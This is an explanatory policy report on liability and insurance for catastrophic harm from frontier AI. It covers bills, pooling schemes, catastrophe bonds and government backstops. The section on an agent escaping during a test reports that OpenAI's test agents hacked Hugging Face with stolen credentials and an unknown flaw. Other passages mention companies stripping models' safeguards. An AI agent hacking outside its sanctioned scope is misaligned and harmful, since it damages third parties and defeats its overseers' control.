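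The bill applies when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage can be added up over 12 months. If a model's bad advice kills 99 people in a year, their families have to rely on ordinary law, but one more death would give all the families a strict liability claim. So a family that sues early may not know which rules will apply.

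The bill covers a developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A training run of that size would take 100,000 of the high-end AI chips common in 2024 roughly a month. The 10²⁶ figure appears in square brackets, so each state can choose its own. The model must also be able to do at least two kinds of intellectual work and to cause a catastrophe of the kind the bill describes.

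Everyone in the "chain of development" is jointly and severally liable. Suppose one developer trains a model, a second makes it far more capable, and the modified model causes $3 billion in damage. Victims could collect the whole amount from the first developer if the second were bankrupt. But the chain includes only frontier developers, so a small company that fine-tuned the model would be excluded, however dangerous its changes were.

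If a company made the harmful model by distillation, which means training a new model on an older model's answers, the chain also includes the older model's developer. A developer whose model a rival distilled without permission might have to argue that its part was too remote to make it liable.

Section 6 of the ARCH Act protects deployers, distributors, cloud companies, end users and universities only from liability under the Act, and preserves their liability "under any other provision of law". This exemption is narrower than the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), suggests when it lists these parties as exempt. Section 8 separately preserves claims for negligence and product liability. If the hospital's chatbot killed 100 patients, their families could claim against the developer under the Act and sue the hospital for negligence.

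The institute has also drafted a companion bill, set out in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), that would make deployers and distributors jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model if their own conduct was a proximate cause. If a state passed both bills, the hospital would be exempt under one but could have to pay for the entire loss under the other.

The ARCH Act therefore channels only the new claim it creates. It does not cap damages or require anyone to carry insurance.

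### Care and cover under the two designs

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. A precaution costing $50 million a year would halve that chance and reduce expected harm by $250 million a year. The ARCH Act would make the developer liable for all $500 billion, but the developer can lose only $40 billion. The precaution would therefore reduce its expected losses by $20 million a year, less than the precaution costs, so the developer does not take it.

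If Trout's plan capped liability at $200 billion and the developer were fully insured up to the cap, at a premium that reflected the precaution, taking the precaution would save it $100 million a year. The developer would therefore take it, even though its legal liability was lower. But if insurers would sell only $10 billion of cover, the saving would be $25 million, counting both the premium and the developer's own assets, and the developer would again not take the precaution. The plan's advantage depends on insurers supplying far more cover than that.

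The designs also affect other companies differently. Under Trout's plan, the hospital would need no insurance against a catastrophe, but it would have less reason to have a nurse check the answers. The ARCH Act leaves the hospital exposed to negligence claims, which gives it a reason to be careful. The hospital would also have a reason to buy its own cover, which would use up some of the insurance available for the same event.

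The ARCH Act's ban on indemnity clauses creates a more immediate insurance problem. It voids any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. An insurance policy is such a contract. The institute presumably meant to stop developers from passing losses to their business customers, and a court might interpret the ban that way. A legislature should still exempt insurance expressly. The companion bill avoids the problem because its ban covers only indemnities from parties in the AI supply chain.

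### An agent escapes during a test

The defendant is easy to choose in the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own agents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, also counts a developer as the deployer when it tests its model before release. OpenAI controlled the precautions too. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers thought important.

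The ARCH Act would cover a test, since it applies to development as well as release. But Hugging Face's known losses were far below $1 billion, so the Act would have helped the company only if a court treated its servers as critical infrastructure. The Act would have applied if the agents had shut down a regional power grid.

Trout's plan might cover the attack as a near miss. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Agents with those skills could perhaps have broken into somewhere more dangerous. Someone would have to decide whether they "easily could have" caused a catastrophe, and Tran expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident. Strict liability for the small loss that did occur would cost the developer little. The main benefit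 of including near misses is that an insurer would investigate and could raise the premium.

Assigning responsibility is harder if someone else contributed, as when Anthropic's partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Trout's plan would make Anthropic pay for the partner's mistake, and his paper does not discuss whether Anthropic could recover the money. Under the ARCH Act, the partner would probably be exempt, but victims could still sue it for negligence.

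A federal bill from October 2026 would set separate liability rules for operators and developers of AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. A company testing its own agents is both operator and developer, so a claimant could rely on whichever rule was easier to satisfy.

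### A criminal misuses an open-weight model

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model and uses it to attack hospitals.

Under the ARCH Act, a frontier developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of release, including harm from models derived from the published one. The bill leaves unclear whether victims of later harm could rely on its general strict liability rule, which has no five-year limit.

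A time limit on the developer's liability makes the risk easier to insure, because the insurer knows when its exposure ends. Another reason for a limit is that defenders have time to prepare for what an old model can do. But published weights remain usable, and falling computing costs could put an old model within reach of more criminals. The developer can influence the risk only before release, so the limit encourages it to discount harm that might happen after the limit ends.

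Insurers would also find open weights hard to cover because the developer can't monitor their use after publication. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, an insurer can check how it monitors customers and how quickly it blocks suspicious ones. With open weights, an insurer covering Trout's exclusive liability would have to rely almost entirely on tests done before release, and might refuse cover.

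Exclusive liability could also protect the criminal from the victims' claims unless the statute made an exception. The nuclear treaties let an operator recover from an individual who meant to cause the damage, and an AI law should allow at least that. The ARCH Act would let victims sue the criminal under other laws.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would take the opposite approach to misuse. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, from spring 2026, a developer would not be responsible for mass deaths, injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage if it had published safety plans and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card". Under the bill, the hospital's victims could recover from the developer only by proving recklessness, which is harder than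 proving negligence.

### A deployer removes the safeguards

Suppose a small company modifies a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and sells it as an "unfiltered" assistant. The change earns the company an extra $1 million a year. It also raises the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, which adds $2 million a year in expected harm.

If a company removes an AI system's safeguards, it seems fair to make that company pay for the resulting harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that removing safeguards should shift liability from the developer to the deployer or user. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act already treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, with a provider's duties.

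The company would face less liability under both developer-centred designs. Trout's plan would shield it from all claims by victims of a Critical AI Occurrence. The ARCH Act would exempt it unless it was itself a frontier developer, though it could still face a negligence claim. The original developer would have to pay and could not enforce a contract requiring the company to cover the developer's liability under the Act.

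The Future of Life Institute's companion bill handles this case better. If the developer proves that a third party substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm, the third party takes the developer's place as manufacturer. This exception does not apply if the developer knew, or should have known, that its release would make the alteration possible. Stripping safeguards from downloaded models is a well-known practice, so a developer of open weights would seldom avoid liability this way.

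But liability alone might not stop the small company from removing the safeguards. If it has only $20 million to lose, removing them adds just $8,000 a year to its expected damages. A developer with $40 billion has a much stronger reason to prevent the change. If it hosts the model, it can forbid the change and cut off a customer that breaks the rules. It can do neither after publishing the weights. So there is a good argument for keeping the developer liable if it hosts the model, and for letting it recover from the deployer. Where the developer has no control, a legislature would need insurance or licensing rules for the deployer.

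### The case for deployers and users

The argument for placing liability on deployers is strongest where the danger comes from how they use AI. A hospital, for example, decides whether to use a chatbot for appointment bookings or drug doses, and how many patients use it. Strict liability would make the hospital consider the harm from each extra use. Victims can also usually identify the hospital, even if they never learn whose model the chatbot relies on.

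Professional users can also take precautions that a developer cannot. A bank that uses an agent to make payments can limit the size of each payment and require staff to approve unusual ones. If the bank did not have to pay for the agent's mistakes, it might decide that these checks were too slow. Ordinary consumers are less suitable as the responsible party, since few could test an agent or pay for a serious accident.

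New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 shows how a law can extend liability too far beyond the AI developer. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* explains that the bill would make any business that "makes available a chatbot" strictly liable for injuries to users. This could include a bakery with a customer-service chatbot on its website, which could remove the chatbot but not retrain the model.

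The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal product liability bill, would hold the developer liable first. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that a deployer could also ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. This would spare most small businesses a long lawsuit while still protecting victims from bearing the loss if the developer is bankrupt.

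A legislature could also treat catastrophes differently from ordinary accidents. It makes sense to hold the developer liable for catastrophes that result from what the model can do, because few deployers could prevent or pay for them. Deployer liability, with a claim against the developer for defects, is better suited to ordinary accidents that depend on where and how a business uses the model.

### Contracts that move the loss

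A contract can change who finally pays without changing whom the victim can sue. If a developer owes $100 million in damages and the hospital using its model has promised to indemnify it, the hospital has to reimburse the developer. The developer then has little reason to fix the model, while the hospital pays for flaws it could not see.

The ARCH Act's findings state that developers "routinely" use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies, but the bill cites no examples. LawAI, a legal think tank, has advised Congress to consider limiting powerful developers' use of indemnities. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) describes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability.

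A large deployer that insists on removing a safeguard may be the right party to pay for any resulting harm, but a complete ban on indemnities would prevent the developer from requiring it to do so. The developer could charge the deployer a higher price instead, but it would have to guess the cost of an accident in advance. A legislature could void all indemnities except those for harm that results from the deployer's changes.

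American banks have recently used contracts to shift losses to consumers. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction by a customer's AI agent as authorized by the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. JPMorgan Chase adopted a similar rule for customers who give an agent access, although it also prohibits them from sharing their login details with one. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said of using such agents, "There's a liability transfer," as More reported in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*.

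If an agent sent $5,000 to the wrong account, these terms would leave the customer to bear the loss or recover it from the agent's developer. The bank has a reasonable argument, because it did not choose the agent and may be unable to tell it apart from the customer. But the customer cannot inspect the agent either, and the terms give the bank less reason to question an odd payment. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that the terms do not automatically override federal consumer protection law.

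Some developers may accept part of the loss to compete for customers. Meta launched its personal agent with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Even if that cover applied to a mistaken payment of $5,000, the customer could still lose $4,000.

European consumers have stronger protection against some kinds of harm. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer, and no contract term can take away the victim's claim. But ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive does not cover lost money, so it would not help with the $5,000 either.

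### Claims across borders

Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives a patient in Manila dangerous advice, she can sue the local company in her own country, but the company may have little money. The American developer's liability is unsettled.

She first needs a court that will hear a claim against the developer. Philippine courts could more easily justify hearing it if the developer had sold its service there than if it had only put the weights online. She could instead sue in the United States, but a judge there might decide that the case belonged in the Philippines. After the Bhopal gas leak, India sued Union Carbide in New York, but in 1986 the judge sent the case to India, on condition that the company accept the Indian courts' authority.

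The court must then decide which country's law applies. It will often choose the law of the place where the harm happened, so one faulty model could lead to claims under fifty different laws. The ARCH Act applies more broadly, to any model that was commercially available in the state that passed it. Read literally, the Act would cover victims in Manila if the catastrophe met its thresholds. American courts would probably resist applying a state law so widely.

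Even if the patient wins at home, the developer may have no assets in the Philippines. Members of the nuclear treaties have to enforce each other's judgments, but the United States has no general treaty of this kind. She would have to ask a court in a U.S. state where the developer has assets to recognize the judgment. American courts often recognize foreign money judgments, but they can refuse if the foreign court was unfair or had no proper authority over the defendant, or if the judgment resulted from fraud or conflicts with important local policy.

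Ecuadorians who won a $9.5 billion pollution judgment against the oil company Chevron had to try to collect it abroad because the company had almost no assets in Ecuador. In 2014, an American judge barred them from collecting in the United States after finding that their lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud. They also failed in Canada, Brazil and Argentina. A judgment obtained without fraud would have had a better chance of being enforced, but the victims would still have needed the money and time to pursue it through several courts.

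The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes it easier for its members to enforce each other's court judgments. The United States signed it in 2022 but had not ratified it by early 2025. The convention lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, which would be a problem for Weil's proposal.

A treaty also does not help victims in countries outside it. Tran notes that the Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a country belonging to one did not automatically create liability for damage in a country belonging to the other. An AI convention that the United States or China declined to join would have a similar gap.

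A country can partly solve the problem of foreign developers by holding someone within its jurisdiction liable. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the Product Liability Directive lets victims claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. A country could also require foreign developers to keep insurance or assets there before they sell their services. Neither method works well for open weights, because people can download them from a developer that does no business in the country.

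## Insuring and pooling losses from advanced AI

Trout's plan would make one AI developer liable for a catastrophe, but this would do little for victims if the developer could not insure against it. As of late 2026, insurers sell AI cover only in small amounts, and many have obtained permission to exclude AI from the ordinary policies businesses already hold.

### Ordinary policies and the new exclusions

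If a retailer's chatbot falsely tells customers that a supplier is under investigation for fraud, the supplier may sue for defamation. The retailer will then claim on its general liability policy, which covers defamation but neither explicitly includes nor excludes statements written by a chatbot. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

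The insurer has charged nothing for this risk, and the customer learns only after a loss whether the policy covers it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a September paper for CSIS, gives the example of cyber policies whose cover depends on how they define "user". A policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not pay for what a rogue agent does.

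Insurers have begun to add explicit AI exclusions to policies that did not mention AI. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that most American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. As *The coverage gap* explains, form CG 40 47 removes cover for both bodily injury and advertising injury, while CG 40 48 leaves cover for bodily injury in place. Under CG 40 48, the retailer would itself have to pay for the defamation, but its insurer might still pay if the chatbot gave bad advice about a ladder and a customer fell. The insurer W.R. Berkley has filed broader wording that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The retailer could then lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved.

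According to Allen, more than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions with state regulators, who have approved over 80% of the requests. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The second number is much larger partly because insurers file separately in each state.

Neither number measures how many customers have lost cover. AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusion, and a spokesman said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers have made only limited use of AI exclusions so far. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in writing in October that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. The filings are therefore better evidence of what insurers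 could do at the next renewal than of what they have done. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

### Specialist policies

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018. It agrees on a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate of 2% for a mortgage-screening tool, and pays if the tool does worse. Hindustan Times puts the upper limit at $50 million. Allen gives the same limit for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, and $25 million for Armilla, which sells cover for false outputs and regulatory violations.

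These policies can leave out the customers and accidents that most need cover. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Some policies apply only to a named model used for a named purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out almost any large language model.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers were covering some threats and excluding others. Some insurers advertised cover for models that become less accurate over time, others for copyright claims or deepfake fraud. But the researchers worked mainly from public descriptions, and they treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound because the contracts may cover less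 than advertised.

### What the largest developers can buy

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Allen cites. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount from its own funds to settle one copyright case. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

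Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer that a company owns to insure itself. A captive can save tax and may give its owner access to reinsurance. But if OpenAI moved $1 billion of its own money into a captive and bought no reinsurance, there would be no more money to compensate victims than before.

Anthropic told investors in the registration statement for its share offering, as quoted by National Law Review, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

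A company has good reason to exaggerate risks in such a document, because investors who later lose money cannot easily complain about a danger the company disclosed. Anthropic's statement is therefore weak evidence of how much coverage insurers could provide. It is more useful as an admission that the company does not expect insurance to cover the worst case.

Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A company that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000, unless an exception applied, such as the developer's promise to cover certain intellectual property claims. The company would need its own insurance for the rest, which insurers are now threatening to withdraw.

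### Why insurers struggle with the risk

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but few AI claims so far are useful for this. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominated the recorded incidents and that lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Even a large number of copyright claims would be almost no help in estimating the chance that an AI agent shuts down a power grid.

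Allen argues that even ordinary AI losses are too varied to price, since they range from C$812 for a false promise by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But these are different risks, and an insurer covering an airline's chatbot does not need to estimate the liability for copying millions of books. The range would be narrower if insurers priced each kind of loss separately.

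Nuclear insurers had no useful loss history either, but by forming a pool they were able to offer $60 million of cover in 1956. That is roughly $700 million in today's money, more than twice the cover OpenAI has reportedly obtained. AI insurers have not yet formed a comparable pool.

A second difficulty is how quickly the technology changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent at the end of a one-year policy could handle tasks eight times as long as at the start, and the previous year's claims would involve much less capable agents. Reactor designs, by contrast, stay in service for decades, so nuclear insurers could expect what they learned at one inspection to remain useful at the next.

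Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test AI systems directly instead of waiting for claims. AIUC already requires customers to pass an audit against its own standard, with outside testing every quarter. But insurers need access to a model to test it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, and the insurers who would have to price that risk were among those excluded.

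The hardest problem is that many customers depend on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million claim, expects ten claims a year, or $50 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never have more than 25. If 400 of the customers instead use one model, and a fault in it has a 1% yearly chance of harming them all, the average cost is the same, but the insurer owes at least $2 billion in a year when that happens. It has to hold enough capital to cover such a year and charge its customers for holding it.

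Aon's Kevin Kalinich, quoted in *The coverage gap*, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from an AI provider's mistake.

Leung and colleagues consider this dependence the only truly new insurance problem that AI creates, though it is at least partly familiar from ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day. Many reactors could also share a flaw, but it would probably not cause accidents at all of them at once, and each accident would happen at a known, licensed site. An AI fault could affect hospitals, banks and airlines at the same time, with no regulator responsible for all of them.

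### Making rival developers pay the excess

Friedman's shared residual liability would draw on the developers' own money instead. Suppose one of five developers causes a $200 billion loss and can pay only $40 billion. The other four owe the remaining $160 billion, divided according to how risky each is. If their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they owe $64 billion, $48 billion, $32 billion and $16 billion. If the developer that owes $48 billion has only $20 billion, $28 billion remains unpaid, and the statute has to specify whether the others cover that too.

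Sharing the excess could make a precaution worthwhile that no developer would take alone. The developer in the earlier example has $40 billion in assets, a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, and a $50 million precaution that would halve that chance. The precaution saves the developer only $20 million a year in expected payments. If four rivals with $40 billion each had to cover the excess, the precaution would together save them a further $80 million. They would gain by paying for it themselves or by forcing the developer to take it.

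Members of a small pool have a much stronger reason to monitor each other. Each rival in this example has a quarter of the excess at stake, compared with about 1% for the owner of one reactor in the nuclear pool. But each would still prefer that another company did the monitoring, and owing a share of the excess does not give a company the right to inspect a competitor's models.

Friedman would set each developer's share with a formula based on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He compares this to the way American banks pay for deposit insurance. These measures reflect how large a developer is more than how careful it is, so a company's share would not change if it doubled its safety testing or fired its safety staff. Banks' contributions also depend on ratings from government examiners, and an AI scheme would need something similar.

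Sharing losses might also encourage recklessness. Friedman's main answer is that the other companies in the pool would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. State guaranty funds work this way, yet insurers' investments became riskier after states introduced them. That evidence may not apply to AI. Guaranty funds gave policyholders less reason to avoid financially weak insurers. The victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be strangers who had never chosen the developer, so even without pooling they could not have made it more careful by taking their business elsewhere.

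Friedman also considers letting the fund pay before the responsible developer fails, for example if the developer is close to an important safety discovery. A regulator should be wary of this exception, since any developer facing bankruptcy could claim to be close to such a discovery. Friedman suggests treating early payments as loans, so the developer would have to repay them if it survived.

Antitrust law could prevent the cooperation that the scheme is meant to produce. Four developers might agree to share test results or pay for joint research. Friedman expects courts to uphold genuine safety cooperation after weighing its benefits against the harm to competition, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. An agreement that one developer should delay a dangerous model is harder to judge, because it could prevent a catastrophe but could also protect the other developers'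 sales. An exemption could allow members to share safety information freely while requiring a regulator to approve any agreement to delay or withdraw a product.

A foreign developer outside the scheme could undercut its members because it would not have to help pay for their accidents. A legislature could require developers to join before selling AI services in the country, but this would not apply to a developer that published open weights and sold nothing there. The legislature could instead impose a levy on the cloud companies that run the model for customers, much as the tanker funds collect from companies that receive oil. A criminal who ran the model on his own machines would still not pay the levy.

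The members may also be short of money when they have to pay. Much of a developer's value depends on the earnings investors expect, and a disaster caused by one model could lead governments to restrict all developers' models. If the $500 billion catastrophe halved the other four developers' assets, they could contribute $80 billion instead of $160 billion. Together with the responsible company's $40 billion, that would cover less than a quarter of victims' losses. The expected saving from the precaution would also fall from $100 million a year to $60 million, which would be just enough to justify taking it.

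Developers could pay earlier by forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, points out that many of the largest American law firms have done this despite being competitors. Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual for AI developers. But a mutual with only five members would spread risk poorly. If their losses were independent, pooling would reduce the standard deviation of each member's yearly cost by 55%, compared with 90% for a pool of 95. If the correlation between the five members' losses were 0.5, because they used similar methods and relied on the same cloud companies, the reduction would be only 23%.

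### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds raise money from outside the industry. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI.

A developer that wants $100 million of cover would set up a separate company to sell $100 million of bonds and keep the proceeds in safe investments. The developer might pay investors 12% a year, or $12 million. If no catastrophe covered by the bonds happens before they mature, investors get their $100 million back. If one does, the money goes toward the losses and investors lose some or all of it.

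The article proposes a payment equal to the average yearly loss plus four to six times that loss, to compensate investors for uncertainty. It assumes an average loss of 2% of the money invested, which gives

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of bonds. According to the article's forecast, the market will reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if governments require the bonds and investors gain confidence. Even $5 billion would cover only 5% of a $100 billion loss. The 2% figure is an assumption, because no such loss has yet occurred.

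Much depends on what triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A scheme could pay faster if it paid as soon as an AI system did something measurable, such as acquiring more than a set amount of computing power without permission, but it might then pay when nobody has been hurt or fail to pay in a real disaster. A third option is to pay once AI losses across the industry exceed a threshold. That avoids arguments over who caused the harm, but it makes each developer's cover depend partly on accidents that developer did not cause. The article suggests a compromise in which a measurable failure moves the money into escrow and a court decision releases it.

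To encourage safety, each developer's payment would depend on an independent rating of its precautions. The incentive would be small at first. If a poor rating added three percentage points to the cost of $100 million of bonds, the developer would pay an extra $3 million a year, whereas the article estimates that leading developers spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance.

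Catastrophe bonds avoid some problems of shared liability. Rival developers need to cooperate only on a common safety rating, and the money is set aside in advance, so it remains available even if a disaster ruins the whole industry. However, investors would lose that money just as their AI shares were falling, so they will demand higher payments or bet against technology shares to protect themselves. Foreign and open-weight developers could decline to issue the bonds. A government could make the bonds a condition of a licence, but this would not cover developers that did not need one.

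AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. Investors might equally refuse because they did not know how to estimate the danger.

### An AI version of Price-Anderson

Several proposals combine private insurance, industry money and government money in layers, as American nuclear law has done. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes a scheme with its own pricing model and oversight, and gives medical risk tools and self-driving cars as examples. The comparison with nuclear power seems weak for these uses. A self-driving car crash usually injures a few people, and car insurers already have long experience of such claims. The comparison is better for a model that could disable a country's hospitals.

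Allen describes a scheme sketched in the AIUC-led report, with a first layer of about $500 million in private money and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool were $20 billion and five developers contributed equally after an accident, a $100 billion loss would use up the first layer and cost each developer $4 billion. That is about 25 times the maximum premium for one reactor, but a company with $40 billion could pay it. The government would have to cover the remaining $79.5 billion. Even the first layer is larger than the cover OpenAI reportedly managed to buy.

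Limiting each developer's bill makes it less likely that one accident would bankrupt them all, but it can also make them less careful. If their liability ended with the industry layer, the $50 million precaution would save the developers and their insurers only about $10 million a year between them, half of what it would save the responsible developer with no scheme. To avoid this, the law could require the responsible developer to pay from its remaining assets before the government paid anything.

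An AI scheme would also need a different trigger from the nuclear one. Officials can easily tell when a reactor has melted down, but a faulty model might cause 10,000 businesses to lose $2 million each. The losses would total $20 billion, yet no single claim would come near $500 million, and thousands of policies from dozens of insurers may be involved. The law would have to state when separate losses count as one event, and whether the scheme protects the developer, its customers' insurers or both.

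Leaving such a definition vague can lead to long disputes, as insurers found after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. The drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. Allen therefore wants the statute to define the kind of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies the event.

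Foreign developers create the same problem here as in Friedman's scheme, and the government must also decide whether to compensate people harmed by a model whose developer never contributed. Compensating them gives that developer free protection, but refusing means that people with the same injuries are treated differently depending on whose model harmed them. Paying the victims and then recovering the money from the developer seems fairer, although the government may never collect it.

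### The four measures in the CSIS paper

Allen would start with a federal database of AI incidents and leave the government backstop until late. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously and receive some protection from enforcement, as pilots do under an American aviation scheme that has run since 1976. A separate law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

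Reporting failures is the cheapest of the four measures and needs no pool. It would help insurers price common failures, such as agents that approve false invoices. It would help much less with catastrophes, since insurers might not be able to estimate how often large failures will happen even from a complete list of small ones. Foreign developers might not report failures, but their customers could report them instead.

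The second measure is a working group of federal and state officials that would recommend how broad the exclusions should be, identify what businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London required a similar declaration for cyber risks from 2020. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, as Allen concedes, but their customers would at least know that they had to find cover elsewhere. The group would not provide any new money to cover a large loss.

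His third measure is the layered backstop, which he would prepare now but adjust once the data and the map existed. The fourth is a system of independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would license to check AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five of them in a pilot starting in July 2027. A company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. An Ohio bill would go much further by creating a presumption that a verified company is not liable for harm in the category the verifier checked. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed a danger.

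Insurers need better information, and cyber insurance suggests that they may not collect it on their own. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research Allen discusses, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and generous terms and enforced few security requirements. But the Ohio bill, like the first version of California's SB 813, would also protect developers from claims, which would give them less reason to buy insurance or take care.

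Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would prevent some conflicts of interest, but a verifier that rejected too many developers would still lose customers. Letting an insurer or a regulator choose the verifier would answer the objection more directly. The non-profit Fathom, which developed the idea of verification organizations, paid for Allen's research.

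Verification could make a small pool work better, because a licensed body could inspect each developer without revealing that developer's secrets to rivals. That would also reduce the antitrust problem. Verification would do little about an open-weight developer that refused inspection, or about changes users made to a model after it passed.

### The argument over a state backstop

Supporters argue that private insurers will never cover correlated losses on this scale unless the government takes the largest ones. Allen points to nuclear power and terrorism, where insurers offered adequate cover only after governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues warn that waiting is dangerous, estimating that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew, as they did from terrorism cover after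 September 2001. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and most of the loss depends on assumptions about how insurers, businesses and investors would react.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom Allen quotes, expect worries about AI's insurability to prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow, as one did for cyber risks. Some people in the insurance industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC has an interest in persuading businesses that their present cover is inadequate.

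The two sides are partly discussing different losses. Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about chatbots that defame people or promise false discounts, because those claims resemble ones that insurers already handle. But growth in that market would not provide $100 billion of cover for a single event. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a large business, and policies for individual companies still fall far short of $100 billion.

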